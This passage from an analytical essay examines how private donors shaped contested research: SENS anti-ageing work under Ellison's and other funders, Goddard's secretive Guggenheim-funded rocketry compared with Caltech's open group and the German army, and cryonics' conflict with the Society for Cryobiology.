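Several of the 28 had links to the Ellison foundation. Austad and Martin reviewed its grant applications. Four others (Ettore Bergamini, Olivia Pereira-Smith, James Smith and Eugenia Wang) had obtained between $5,000 and about $15,000 from it for meetings or publications. These links are poor evidence that Ellison's money turned anyone against SENS, since de Grey had received the same kind of grant and the field was small. But because Ellison left funding decisions to experts, a scientist who asked the foundation to pay for part of de Grey's plan would have faced two reviewers who had publicly rejected it.

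### The $20,000 challenge

MIT's magazine Technology Review had already tried to settle the matter with a prize. Its editor, Jason Pontin, had heard biologists criticise SENS in private but could find none who would do so in public. In July 2005, he offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist working on ageing who could convince independent referees that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge* quotes the announcement. The magazine pledged half the money, and the Methuselah Foundation, which supported de Grey, pledged the other half.

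*Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*, posted by the blogger crabsallover (2010), reprints the July 2006 verdict. Five teams entered and three met the terms. De Grey answered all three, and the challengers responded. The judges were the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the genome scientist Craig Venter, the former Microsoft technology chief Nathan Myhrvold, and two founders of medical technology companies, Anita Goel and Vikram Kumar. They decided that no team had met the standard, but also that de Grey had not defended SENS convincingly. Myhrvold, who wrote their summary, placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas" and expected most of de Grey's claims to turn out wrong.

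The judges unanimously thought *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, by Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues, was the most eloquent entry. It attacked de Grey's proposal for preventing cancer. Telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, usually shorten as cells divide, and most cancers keep growing by switching on an enzyme that lengthens them again. De Grey wanted to delete the genes for lengthening telomeres from a large fraction of the body's cells.

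Estep and colleagues pointed out that this would require several separate deletions in each of several trillion cells, and that no existing method came anywhere near doing this. A treatment that missed only one cell in a million would leave three million untreated cells out of three trillion. They also cited mice that could not make the enzyme. Once their telomeres had shortened to human length, these mice had more cancers of some kinds and died younger.

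Technology Review paid its half of the prize, $10,000, to Estep's team, which donated it to the American Federation for Aging Research. David Gobel, a director of the Methuselah Foundation, told Live Science that the challengers had lost and should have received nothing. But he was pleased that critics had gone on the record "instead of deriding it behind closed doors".

Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, objected that none of the judges was an expert on ageing. As an example of what he called misrepresentation, he pointed to a mouse study that de Grey had cited as evidence that one kind of age-related change in gene activity slows in later life. According to Estep, only a mutant strain showed a plateau, and in the normal mice the change continued at all ages. He complained that the judges had not looked into such errors.

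The challenge was a poor test of whether SENS deserved funding, because an idea can be worth debating without deserving several million dollars a year. De Grey's own timetable was a better test. Estep and colleagues quote him as saying that every part of the plan should work in mice within ten years, and that humans might take only another ten. Both periods have passed, and nobody has a complete set of treatments even for mice.

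### Clearing out old cells

The most successful part of SENS concerns senescent cells, which have permanently stopped dividing but stay alive and release substances that inflame surrounding tissue. De Grey included them in his first list of damage in 2002, when nobody knew whether they caused ageing or merely accumulated with it.

A team at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota tested this in 2011. According to the review *Role of cellular senescence in inflammation and regeneration*, the team used mice with a mutation that made them age unusually fast, and gave them an artificial gene that made senescent cells die when the mice received a certain drug. Removing the cells delayed muscle wasting, cataracts and the loss of fat. The same group later found that the treatment raised the median lifespan of normally ageing mice of both sexes.

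De Grey's supporters can fairly say that he backed treatments aimed at senescent cells when most specialists dismissed his plan, SENS. *Cellular Senescence*, a 2021 review, acknowledges that many people regard SENS as science fiction but describes these treatments as among the most promising routes to longer life.

The claim that his donors rescued the subject is much harder to defend. Campisi, one of its leading researchers, received a Senior Scholar Award from Ellison's foundation, two long-term awards from the NIA and a prize from the Glenn Foundation, according to Aging's *Editorial Board*. Conventional funders were therefore already paying for the biology that the 2011 experiment depended on.

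The results since then have been modest. *Anti-aging*, a sceptical review from 2021, found only two studies in which drugs that kill senescent cells had lengthened the lives of mammals. In one, median lifespan rose from 937 to 996 days, or 6.3 per cent, and the drugs' other effects might explain part of the gain. *Senescence in Cancer*, a review from 2026, says that the direct evidence that senescent cells drive decline comes from genetically altered animals, and that much of the other evidence is correlational.

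Campisi also co-founded a company, Unity Biotechnology, to develop such drugs. UNITY Biotechnology (2025) reported on a trial in people with an eye disease caused by diabetes. Their vision improved about as much as that of patients on a standard drug, but the trial did not show statistically that the new drug was no worse. The company's shareholders voted to close it in September 2025, as *Unity Biotechnology stockholders approve company liquidation and dissolution plan* (2025) reports. The failure of one eye drug is weak evidence about whether clearing these cells could slow ageing in the rest of the body, but nobody has yet shown that it does in people.

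Work on mitochondrial genes is a better example of donors sustaining research that few other groups were pursuing. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, and de Grey wanted to put spare copies of its genes in the cell's nucleus, where they would be safer. In 2016 the SENS foundation's laboratory reported that it had done this for two genes in human cells with a faulty mitochondrial gene, and had restored some of the lost function.

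The cancer proposal, by contrast, seems to have been a weak idea that donors protected. De Grey presented SENS as a complete list of the damage that mattered, so dropping any item would have undermined the whole plan. Ellison's reviewers could lose interest in one scholar's subject without reflecting badly on the other 49.

Experts can be too enthusiastic as well. Enzymes called sirtuins became fashionable after researchers reported that extra copies of a sirtuin gene could lengthen the life of yeast by up to 70 per cent, a figure that *Antiaging Strategies and Remedies* repeats. Leonard Guarente, one of the 28 critics of SENS, was a pioneer of this work, and Ellison's scholars were still presenting results on sirtuins in 2012. But by then resveratrol, a compound in red wine that some researchers believed activated sirtuins, had failed to lengthen the lives of ordinary mice in the NIA's own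 testing programme.

### A founder who was also a donor

In August 2021 two women who worked in the field publicly accused de Grey, the founder of the SENS Research Foundation, of sexual harassment, which he denied. The foundation suspended him and hired outside investigators. Later that month it dismissed him, saying that he had interfered with the investigation.

The foundation had enough money for the time being, because supporters had given it more than $20 million in cryptocurrency that summer. But de Grey had written its scientific plan, raised much of its money and been one of its largest donors. Many other donors gave because of him, and some objected to his removal. In 2022 he started a new organisation, the LEV Foundation, to test combinations of treatments in mice, so the same small group of donors now had two institutions to choose between. The older foundation merged with another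 longevity charity in 2024.

Resource dependence theory would predict that an organisation in this position would struggle to discipline its leader. To its credit, the foundation did discipline de Grey. A second large donor would have done little to protect the foundation from this crisis if that donor had also given because of de Grey. The crisis hardly affected ageing research as a whole, because few outside laboratories relied on the foundation.

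### Who pays now

When Ellison was giving, Best described Ellison's foundation as the second-largest funder of ageing research, after the NIA. The field has since received several much larger sums.

| Funder | Main source of money | Scale | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute on Aging | US government | About $4.5 billion in 2024, much of it for Alzheimer's disease | Mostly university research |
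| Hevolution Foundation | Saudi government | Up to $1 billion a year, as planned at its launch | Grants to scientists; investments in companies |
| Altos Labs | Investors, reportedly including Yuri Milner and Jeff Bezos | $3 billion at its launch in 2022 | Its own laboratories, which try to rejuvenate cells |
| Retro Biosciences | Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI | $180 million to start the company | Its own work on rejuvenating cells and on how they recycle waste |

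The number of independent funders has grown, but the number available to a university scientist who needs a grant has grown less. Altos and Retro are companies that mainly employ their own researchers, and they may keep results secret for commercial reasons. Among large funders that give grants to outside researchers, Hevolution has more or less replaced Ellison.

Hevolution also relies on established specialists for advice. AFAR, the federation that Estep's team gave its prize money to, runs one of Hevolution's award schemes for new investigators. Outside reviewers read the initial applications, a committee recommends the best full applications, and Hevolution makes the final decision. This should keep out weak proposals, but if the committee's members also review for the NIA, the two funders will often agree about which ideas are too strange to support.

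The range of approaches has grown too. *Antiaging Strategies and Remedies* describes how research focused on genes in the 1990s, expanded to stem cells and gene therapy in the 2000s, and has since come to include drugs against senescent cells and the diabetes drug metformin. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay from 2025, describes a rapid increase in research on the biology of ageing over ten years.

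However, much of the new private money has gone to a single approach, cellular reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes could return an adult cell to something like an embryonic state. Altos, Retro and NewLimit (co-founded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Brian Armstrong) all hope to use a milder version of this process to make old cells behave like young ones. Yamanaka was studying stem cells, and no longevity donor had asked for the discovery. The new patrons rushed to fund work on a promising result that already existed, much as SETI's donors kept funding radio searches.

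Their aim is still closer to de Grey's than to Sprott's, because they want to reverse ageing in cells, not just explain it. De Grey's donors may have helped make that ambition respectable, but the success of reprogramming in laboratory animals probably did more.

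## Did protected money weaken testing? Goddard and his rivals

Robert Goddard could keep his Guggenheim grants without publishing his results, working with other engineers or convincing anyone outside a small circle that his rockets worked. This protection probably weakened his testing. But Goddard was secretive long before he had the money, and the Guggenheims urged him to publish and collaborate. When he refused, they made the mistake of continuing to fund him on the same terms.

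### From $500 instalments to $25,000 a year

Goddard's first patron, the Smithsonian, gave him little money and wanted to see results. It granted him $5,000 in 1917, and small instalments brought the total to $10,000 by 1927, according to NASA Earth Observatory, and eventually to $12,750. Goddard spent several years on a rocket that would fire powder cartridges in succession, like a machine gun, but the loading mechanism kept jamming. Around 1921 he changed to liquid fuel. Two years later Charles Abbot, his main supporter at the Smithsonian, wrote that he was "consumed with impatience" to see a rocket go up, according to *The Rocket Man* in Invention & Technology. The first liquid-fuel rocket flew in March 1926, rising 41 feet and landing 184 feet away.

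The Smithsonian had also published Goddard's first important paper on rockets, in 1919, after the head of his department at Clark University pressed him to write up his work. Newspapers seized on the paper. The New York Times' *A Severe Stain on Credulity* (1920) accepted that a rocket might carry instruments to the top of the atmosphere but denied that it could work any higher, saying it would have nothing to push against. It added that Goddard "only seems to lack the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools." Goddard had already fired a rocket motor in a vacuum chamber, where it worked about 20 per cent better than in air. The newspaper printed a retraction in July 1969, shortly before astronauts landed on the Moon.

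In July 1929 the noise of another test brought police and ambulances to the farm Goddard was using, and the state fire marshal ordered him to fly his rockets elsewhere. Goddard dreaded publicity, but the press coverage caught the attention of Charles Lindbergh, who visited him that November. Goddard told Lindbergh that with $25,000 a year he might do in four years what would otherwise take a lifetime. Lindbergh persuaded the Carnegie Institution to give $5,000 and Daniel Guggenheim, who became Goddard's best patron, to promise $100,000 over four years.

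Sources give two totals for the Guggenheims' gifts, $183,500 and, in Smithsonian magazine's *Reaching Toward Space*, $188,500. The $5,000 difference is exactly the size of the Carnegie grant, so somebody may have counted that grant as Guggenheim money, though this is a guess. American Heritage puts all Goddard's grants at $209,940. After subtracting the Smithsonian's $12,750 and Carnegie's $5,000, the lower Guggenheim total leaves $8,690 for Clark University and everyone else, and the higher one leaves $3,690. Both remainders are too small to include the $20,000 that the Army Signal Corps gave Goddard during the First World War, which confirms that the $209,940 leaves out military money.

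### What the Guggenheims asked for

According to Goddard's 1936 paper, the family would pay for two years' work, and an advisory committee would then decide whether the results justified two more. Its nine members included Lindbergh, Abbot, the president of Clark University and the physicist Robert Millikan, who ran Caltech. Goddard mentions no duty to publish. He instead sent private reports to the Guggenheim Foundation and to Lindbergh.

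The committee met in May 1932, a month after Goddard had first flown a rocket with a gyroscope. The gyroscope was supposed to keep the rocket upright by pushing small vanes into the exhaust, but the rocket rose a short distance and crashed. Goddard felt the vanes in the wreckage and found that the ones that should have moved into the exhaust were warm, so he concluded that the mechanism had worked but the vanes were too small. The committee voted for two more years of funding. This seems reasonable, since long-term funding is meant to carry a project through early failures, and his later rockets did fly with larger vanes. But the committee included no other rocket builder who could have told him what he was doing wrong.

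The Depression then interrupted the grants, and Goddard did not resume flights until his funding returned in 1934. In September 1935 Lindbergh and Daniel's son Harry, who now headed the foundation, came to Roswell, New Mexico, to watch, but both attempted launches failed. Before leaving, they urged Goddard to publish a report and to give a rocket to a museum.

He did both, in ways that revealed as little as possible. The Smithsonian published his second paper in March 1936, with ten pages of text and twelve of photographs. The paper told the public about the 1926 flight for the first time but gave no engineering details. Goddard also sent the Smithsonian a rocket, on condition that nobody show it to anyone without his permission. It stayed in a basement for more than a decade.

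In 1938 Harry Guggenheim urged Goddard to work with other groups, including Caltech's. Goddard answered that this would not be worthwhile that year because institutions took too much time and money to solve problems. The foundation kept paying him until 1941.

### How well Goddard tested his rockets

American Heritage counts 103 static tests, in which Goddard ran a rocket or component while it was held down, and 48 flight tests. Thirty-eight of the 48 rockets flew, including all of the last 26. None went higher than about 9,000 feet, although in 1916 he had told the Smithsonian that he could build a rocket to reach several hundred miles.

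Goddard attempted only about five flights a year, and he learned less from each than he could have. J. D. Hunley, a NASA historian quoted in Invention & Technology, says Goddard usually changed several parts at once between tests. After one rocket exploded in the air in 1931, he reduced the flow of petrol, altered the combustion chamber and the way liquid oxygen cooled it, modified the parachute release, resized the petrol tank and shortened the rocket by more than two feet. If the next rocket had flown perfectly, he would not have known which change had mattered.

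Goddard had some excuse for changing several things at once, because with so few flights, testing one change at a time would have taken decades. But he could have tried more of the changes on the ground first. He was a careful experimenter there. In his static tests of 1930–1932, he varied how the liquids entered the chamber, their proportions, and the chamber's size and shape, while a revolving drum recorded the thrust. Launius and Coopersmith (2025), in *The origins of liquid-fueled rockets*, also credit scientific method with leading him towards the 1926 flight. He was weaker at combining parts into a reliable rocket, and other engineers would have helped him most with that.

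Cooling is a likely example. Goddard protected his combustion chambers with a thin curtain of liquid fuel or oxygen along the inner wall, but the walls kept burning through. Decades earlier, he had thought of cooling the chamber by passing the fuel between two walls before burning it. He never used this method in a rocket, but German engineers used it in the V-2. Theodore von Kármán, who ran Caltech's aeronautical laboratory, thought secrecy had this effect in general, because "one can easily go in the wrong direction and never know it."

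Lindbergh also worried about the testing. He wrote to Harry Guggenheim that Goddard tended to underrate the importance of actual flights, and that only a specialist could judge such work unless it led to something easier to understand. The foundation faced this problem because Goddard sent it detailed reports that almost none of their readers could check, and he refused to share them with people qualified to do so.

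### The group at Caltech

Caltech's rocket group began in 1936 without a patron. Frank Malina, a graduate student, wanted to write his thesis on rockets. John Parsons, a self-taught chemist, and Edward Forman, a mechanic, wanted to build one. Von Kármán let all three work at the laboratory, although Parsons and Forman were neither students nor staff. He could find no money for them, and Malina (1986), in *The Rocket Pioneers*, recalled that they worked for three years without pay, mostly at night and at weekends, with partly second-hand equipment.

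They started by reading what earlier pioneers had published and concluded that nobody yet knew enough to design an engine that would lift instruments higher than a balloon could. They saw no point in designing the rocket's body, stabiliser or parachute until somebody did, so they tested motors. Parsons and Forman found this dull and fired some small powder rockets anyway.

The first test, in October 1936, ended when an oxygen hose caught fire. By January 1937 a motor had run for 44 seconds. Meanwhile, Malina and another student, Apollo Smith, calculated how high a rocket could go with a given weight, thrust and fuel supply. They presented the analysis at a professional meeting in January 1938 and published it in a journal that year. It showed that engineers could develop a rocket to carry instruments up to 1,000 miles.

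Lindbergh's and Malina's criticisms both fit Goddard, although they seem to contradict each other. Lindbergh wanted more flights, while Malina thought that pioneers harmed their own cause by flying too soon, because they were under pressure to impress backers and the attempts usually disappointed them. Goddard was working on a dozen problems at once, so he built complete rockets before their parts were reliable, and building them left time for few flights.

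The group's first money came from explaining its work in public. Malina described the first year's results at a laboratory seminar in April 1937. Afterward Weld Arnold, an assistant in astrophysics, offered $1,000 if he could join as photographer. He brought the first $100 in one- and five-dollar bills wrapped in newspaper. Engineering and Science's *Research and Development at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, GALCIT* (1946) confirms that Arnold's gift financed the early research. In August 1938 an aircraft company asked whether rockets could help heavy flying boats take off, and Malina wrote it a report. That December he gave a similar report to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and the Academy paid $1,000 for a study of the problem. The Army Air Corps followed with a $10,000 contract in July 1939.

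Open work had its risks too. An Army ordnance officer who visited in October 1938 told the group that rockets had little military use. Serious scientists still thought so badly of the word "rocket" that Malina and von Kármán used "jet" instead in their proposals. A failed experiment with nitrogen dioxide covered much of the laboratory's equipment in rust, and the group had to move its experiments outside the next day.

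### Malina's visit to Roswell

Goddard came to Caltech in August 1936 to see Millikan, who arranged for Malina to talk to him briefly. A month later Malina visited Goddard at Roswell. Goddard and his wife were friendly and gave him lunch. They showed him the workshop, the launching tower and the static test stand, but no part of the rocket. Goddard would say nothing technical beyond what was in his 1936 paper, which Malina had already read and thought too general to be of much use.

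Malina had the impression that Goddard regarded rockets as his private preserve and other people working on them as intruders. He first published this account in 1968, more than thirty years later, when he had co-founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and had reason to think his own way had been better. Goddard's letter to Millikan gives a more sympathetic explanation. Launius and Coopersmith report that he wrote that he could not hand over years of unfinished work "for use as a student's thesis". Many scientists would have felt the same. But Goddard had been working on liquid-fuel rockets for 15 years, and he had not published the details for anyone else either.

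Millikan sat on the committee that advised Goddard's patron and also ran the institute where Goddard's most promising American rivals were working. He could introduce the two sides, but only the foundation could have made them cooperate, by setting it as a condition of the next grant.

### One family, two kinds of gift

The family had also paid for the Guggenheim Aeronautical Laboratory, which took Malina in, but its researchers did not become secretive. They held weekly seminars, let outsiders join and talked freely to journalists.

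The Guggenheims paid Goddard to build rockets but paid Caltech to study aircraft, which complicates the comparison between Goddard and Caltech's rocket group. The group had the use of a building, a famous supervisor and colleagues who could criticise its plans, but it got none of the family's money for its experiments. It had to explain itself to outsiders because it was poor, and a well-funded group at Caltech might have done so less.

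The family could have tested this cheaply. Its grants to Goddard averaged about $20,000 for each year he worked at Roswell. About a twentieth of one year's grant would have matched Arnold's entire gift to the Caltech group and given the foundation a second opinion on its main investment. Harry Guggenheim knew about the group by 1938, when he suggested that Goddard work with it.

In return for public money, Caltech let its customers set the agenda. Malina's group had wanted to send instruments to great heights, but from 1939 it worked on getting heavy aircraft off the ground because the Air Corps wanted help with that. The Army also classified the research, so the members could not publish freely between 1940 and 1946 either. Goddard's protected money let him keep trying for high altitude until 1941. The Caltech group had a better method at that time, but its rockets were not yet better than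 his, since none had flown higher than Parsons and Forman's small models.

### Goddard and the German army

The German army began work on solid-fuel rockets in 1929 and on liquid fuel by 1931, and within a few years its rockets were flying higher than Goddard's. The table shows the best each side had achieved by the end of each year listed.

| By the end of | Goddard's thrust and altitude | German thrust and altitude |
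|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 289 pounds; 2,000 feet | Liquid-fuel work had begun |
| 1934 | No new flights | About 600 pounds; 12,000 feet (A-2) |
| 1939 | Under 985 pounds; about 9,000 feet | 3,305 pounds; 40,000 feet (A-5) |
| 1942 | 985 pounds; about 9,000 feet | About 55,000 pounds; over 300,000 feet (V-2) |

Most of the German figures come from Smithsonian magazine's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry*. The article dates the A-2's best flight to 1936 in one place but says elsewhere that the rocket had overtaken Goddard by 1934, which fits better with other accounts of von Braun's work. It says only that the A-5 had reached its height by 1941, while American Heritage gives 1939.

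Comparing Goddard's rockets with the German ones of 1942 is not a good way to judge his methods, because the German programme eventually cost several billion dollars, more than 10,000 times his grants. The A-2 is a fairer comparison, because the German army flew it before spending on a huge scale. It went higher than anything Goddard ever launched, including the rockets he built with about seven more years of Guggenheim money. Goddard could not pay for flights between 1932 and 1934, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. He also had a few machinists to help him, whereas von Braun shared the work with colleagues.

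Von Braun later wrote that "Until 1936, Goddard was ahead of us all." This is hard to reconcile with the altitudes their rockets reached, and he may have written it partly out of courtesy to a dead pioneer. It is more believable as a judgement on design. By 1935 Goddard had repeatedly flown rockets that a gyroscope kept roughly upright, and he had fired a liquid-fuel motor with pumps in 1923.

The Germans were at least as secretive as Goddard. They worked under military security and published nothing useful to a rival, yet they made rapid progress. Unlike Goddard, they had hundreds or thousands of specialists in aerodynamics, materials and heat who could find faults in one another's work. A large secret laboratory can therefore test its ideas well, though the rest of the field learns nothing from it.

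### The money, the man and the ridicule

Most of Goddard's secrecy came before the Guggenheims funded him. He kept secret notebooks as a student. In 1918 he wrote an essay about humanity leaving a dying solar system, sealed it in an envelope labelled as formulas for silvering mirrors, and put it in a friend's safe. By about 1922 he had hired an armed watchman for his laboratory and made his assistants sign a pledge of secrecy. That year the German-speaking rocket theorist Hermann Oberth asked him to share his research, and Goddard later suspected Oberth of stealing his ideas. In 1926 he asked the Smithsonian not to announce the first liquid-fuel flight.

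Some of Goddard's secrecy came before the ridicule of 1920, which historians often blame for it. He first responded to the press by giving interviews and writing an article for Scientific American, not by withdrawing. He went to Roswell, New Mexico, ten years later for the weather and the open land, after the fire marshal had stopped his flights in Massachusetts. Launius and Coopersmith write instead that he retreated there because he could not withstand the ridicule. The mockery probably strengthened a habit he already had, but fear of German competitors and of losing credit for his inventions seems to have mattered at least as much.

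Goddard published one substantial paper on his rockets from 1917 to 1929, when he had small grants, and one more from 1930 to 1941, when he had large ones from the Guggenheims. He wrote the first because his head of department pressed him and the second because Lindbergh did. Two papers are a very small sample, but they suggest that the Guggenheim money did not make him more secretive, and that he would publish when somebody he respected insisted.

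So the form of the gift mattered mainly because it did not require Goddard to change his habits. The Guggenheims had more power over him than most patrons have over a scientist, but they hardly used it. At no cost to themselves, they could have required him, for example, to publish a full technical report every two years or let one outside engineer inspect his designs. He might have refused, but he had no other patron to turn to. When the grants stopped in 1932, he approached military and philanthropic donors, who praised him but gave him no money, and he had to ask the Smithsonian for $250.

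### Patents and influence

According to Smithsonian magazine, Goddard's rocketry "had no real impact" on his field during or after the war. American rockets after 1945 developed from the V-2. Von Kármán likewise described Goddard as being on a branch that died, although von Kármán's own pupils were on a competing branch.

The evidence on the other side is mostly legal. Goddard held 241 patents, and American Heritage says that engineers recognise more than 200 of them as earlier versions of ideas in modern space rockets. In 1951 his widow and the Guggenheim Foundation sued the government for using his inventions. In 1960 the government paid them $1 million, over five times what the Guggenheims had spent on him.

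The settlement shows that Goddard had thought of these things first, but it is weak evidence that anyone learned them from him, because an engineer can infringe a patent without reading it. The government also had another reason to be generous, since Americans were eager to honour a rocket pioneer of their own after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Patents are public, so Goddard was less secretive than his behaviour suggests, but a patent describes a device, not how it performed in tests or why earlier versions failed.

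Goddard believed that the Germans had copied him. When he examined parts of a V-2 in 1945, he found that it used liquid oxygen, turbine-driven pumps, and gyroscope-controlled vanes in the exhaust, all of which he had used himself. American Heritage says an earlier German rocket may have borrowed from his patents. Smithsonian magazine and National Geographic's *The man who proved rockets could reach space was mocked* both say that the Germans worked independently. This seems more likely, because there are few ways to burn two liquids in a light rocket and keep it on course, and the V-2's cooling and guidance differed from those of Goddard's rockets.

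Goddard's publications did influence people. The 1919 paper helped to inspire rocket societies in several countries, and Malina and Smith matched the engine in one of their calculations to his reported results. "No real impact" is therefore too strong, but nearly all the impact came from work that the Smithsonian had funded with a few thousand dollars. The Guggenheims funded a decade of more advanced research, but other engineers saw very little of it while it could still have helped them. *The Papers of Robert H. Goddard* (Goddard and Pendray, 1970), three volumes of his reports, letters and notebooks edited by his widow and the rocket enthusiast G. Edward Pendray, runs to 1,700 pages and appeared a year after the first Moon landing.

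## Did private money cost a field its standing? Cryonics and SETI

Cryonics and SETI both lost standing before they came to depend on private donors. Cryobiologists were pushing colleagues away from cryonics by about 1970, roughly a decade before Saul Kent and Bill Faloon had a business that could support it. Congress ended NASA's SETI programme when private money was still a small part of the field's funding. Donors kept some research going in both fields but did not restore either one's reputation. NASA later mentioned SETI's private funding when it left the subject out of its plans.

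### Cryobiologists turn against cryonics

In 1964 Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, published *The Prospect of Immortality*, which proposed freezing the dead until medicine could revive them. Some cryobiologists were at first willing to help. *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) lists five who still sat on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council in March 1969. Mike Darwin was a cryonicist who described himself as one of the "generals" in a war between the two groups, so his account is partisan, but it draws on letters from both sides. It also includes the recollections of Kent, the secretary of the Cryonics Society of New York, who said he telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe in July 1968, when the society suddenly had its first patient, and that Rowe gave him practical advice on the freezing. Rowe later became one of the sternest critics of cryonics.

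Some cryobiologists also took money. Armand Karow accepted a grant from the New York society and named it as a supporter of his work on freezing rat hearts. Colleagues reproached him, and he believed his links with cryonics had kept him off the editorial board of the journal *Cryobiology*. By early 1970 colleagues had pressed all the cryobiologists on the council to resign. But John Baust took money from two Texas millionaires for similar research in the late 1960s and later became president of the Society for Cryobiology, so private money alone evidently did not ruin a career. Karow had also written a column for the New York society's newsletter for nearly two years, which tied him to cryonics more publicly.

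Most cryobiologists probably objected more to the practice than to the money. Cryonics groups were freezing people with untested methods and little skill. Charles Platt, a writer whom Kent later employed, recounts in his memoir *Saul Kent's Grand Obsession* (Biostasis) that Darwin, then 17, spent a Christmas holiday at the New York facility and found it filthy. One morning Kent woke him and had him freeze a woman who had just died, because Kent thought the boy would do it better. In California, Robert Nelson, a former television repairman, let bodies in his care thaw, which became public in 1979.

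Darwin compares cryonicists with people paralysed by spinal injuries, who also paid for research that most doctors thought hopeless and found scientists glad to take their money. But those patients asked for research into a cure, whereas the cryonics societies were already offering a treatment.

In April 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky wrote to California's funeral board, calling cryonics a "gruesome practice, or rather cult" and asking for an investigation. He argued that enzymes released soon after death would digest the brain's cells, and that freezing would add irreparable damage. Darwin answered the point about enzymes well by citing a 1972 study of fatally poisoned liver cells. Most of the compartments holding these enzymes were still intact after four hours, though this evidence did not address the damage from freezing.

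Cryonics magazine (1982) reported that its editors had received a draft policy on "cadaver freezing" the previous September, apparently written by Harold Meryman, president of the Society for Cryobiology. In September 1982 the Society adopted a bylaw allowing its governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse or expel anyone who practised or promoted freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. Cryonics (1983) reported that members also voted on a policy statement. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (ciphergoth, 2010) reproduces the text, which respected people's right to decide what happened to their bodies but held that "cadaver freezing is not science".

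The informal exclusion therefore came well before cryonics depended on Kent and Faloon, though their first grants may have overlapped with the formal rule. But Kent was already part of the field when it was discredited. He had been one of its main publicists since 1965, and wrote in 1973 that the movement had failed at everything except getting "an enormous amount of publicity".

### What the supplement money paid for

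Kent moved to Florida, where he and Faloon began selling anti-ageing vitamins by post. An appearance on a national television talk show brought them far more customers than cryonics had ever attracted. They put more than $200,000 of their profits into Cryovita, a laboratory where Darwin worked with Jerry Leaf, who had learned surgery on cooled patients at the University of California, Los Angeles. Leaf and Darwin devised a procedure for the first hours after death. A team waits at the bedside until a doctor declares death, then cools the patient in an ice bath, keeps the blood moving with a chest-compression machine, and then replaces the blood with an organ-preserving solution.

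The business that paid for this also had a reputation problem. In February 1987 federal agents raided it, and the Food and Drug Administration accused it of making unapproved medical claims for its products. The case ended in 1996 in what Platt regards as a total vindication, but by then legal fees had taken much of the money that might have gone to research.

With the case over, Kent and Faloon could finance research on a larger scale. 21st Century Medicine, in California, studied how to preserve organs and brains without ice. Critical Care Research, which split off from it, studied how to limit brain injury between the heart stopping and the start of preservation. Its staff published in ordinary medical journals. In 2001, for example, they reported that washing dogs' lungs with a cold liquid cooled the animals by half a degree Celsius a minute. This method could also help hospitals treat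 cardiac arrest.

### A kidney and some brains

Ice is the main obstacle to storing an organ, because its crystals damage cells and blood vessels. Vitrification avoids ice by replacing much of the water with antifreeze chemicals, so that the tissue hardens into a glass as it cools. But these chemicals are toxic in high concentrations and spread unevenly through a large organ. The glass can also crack, and ice can form during rewarming.

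In 2009 Gregory Fahy and colleagues at 21st Century Medicine described a rabbit kidney that they had vitrified at about −135°C, rewarmed and transplanted. As the rabbit's only kidney, it kept the animal alive for 48 days, until the researchers killed the rabbit to examine the organ. The inner part of the kidney had absorbed too little antifreeze and was damaged. The experiment showed that a whole organ can work again after vitrification, although it was a single success. A kidney can still filter blood after losing a good deal of tissue, so the result is weak evidence about whether a brain would keep its memories. In 2023 a group at the University of Minnesota stored vitrified rat kidneys for up to 100 days, warmed them evenly with magnetic nanoparticles, and transplanted them into rats, which the kidneys then kept alive.

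Research on preserving brains has mostly tested whether their structure survives. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth helped found, offered prizes for preserving the connections between neurons throughout a brain. Robert McIntyre and Fahy pumped glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place, through the blood vessels of rabbit and pig brains. Over several hours they added antifreeze until it reached a concentration of 65 per cent, then cooled the brains to −135°C. Electron microscope images taken after rewarming showed clear synapses and traceable nerve fibres in many regions. The foundation awarded its small-mammal prize for a rabbit brain in 2016 and its large-mammal prize for a pig brain in 2018.

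The method kills every cell, so nobody could revive such a brain by warming it. A future scientist would have to read the brain's structure and rebuild or copy the person from it, and nobody knows whether the structure visible under a microscope contains everything that makes up a memory. Cryonics organisations were not preserving patients this way. Cryonics (2018) printed a formal statement because so many people had asked whether Alcor, the largest American cryonics organisation, would adopt the method. Alcor still uses M22, a vitrification solution from 21st Century Medicine that does not fix the tissue.

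The human studies reported in 2026 are closer to what cryonics patients receive. L. Stephen Coles, who studied ageing, died of pancreatic cancer in 2014. He had asked his friend Fahy to examine how preservation affected his brain, especially whether the brain cracked. After it had been stored for more than ten years, Fahy described it as "astonishingly well preserved", according to Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, an advocacy newsletter. A separate study by Fahy's company reported encouraging results on whether M22 preserves the brain's microscopic structure.

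John Bischof, one of the Minnesota researchers, replied that "this brain is not alive". Good structure is necessary for revival but does not show that any cell could work again. The Coles study also covers only one brain, and the man who judged it was the patient's friend and the chief scientist of a company that develops preservation methods.

According to Platt, Kent privately believed that cryonics would not win wide acceptance until somebody revived a whole mammal from cryopreservation, which nobody has done.

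### Whether better science helped

The research clearly helped Fahy's reputation. Platt recalls that Kent spent years persuading a professional cryobiologist, almost certainly Fahy, to join the laboratory despite the risk of expulsion from the Society, and that Kent considered this his greatest achievement. Fahy later became the Society's president. The 1982 rule was less strict than Platt suggests. It applied to people who froze the dead or promoted doing so, and vitrifying rabbit kidneys did not break it.

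Cryonics itself gained much less. The Society dropped the rule in December 2017, and Alcor's magazine announced that the Society was "No Longer Openly Hostile to Cryonics". In its 2018 position statement, the Society still treats storing the dead for possible revival as speculation or hope, outside its scientific work. It no longer threatens cryonicists in particular with expulsion, but its scientific judgement has hardly changed since 1982. The rabbit-brain prize may have helped soften its tone, but many people involved in the earlier disputes had also retired or died by then.

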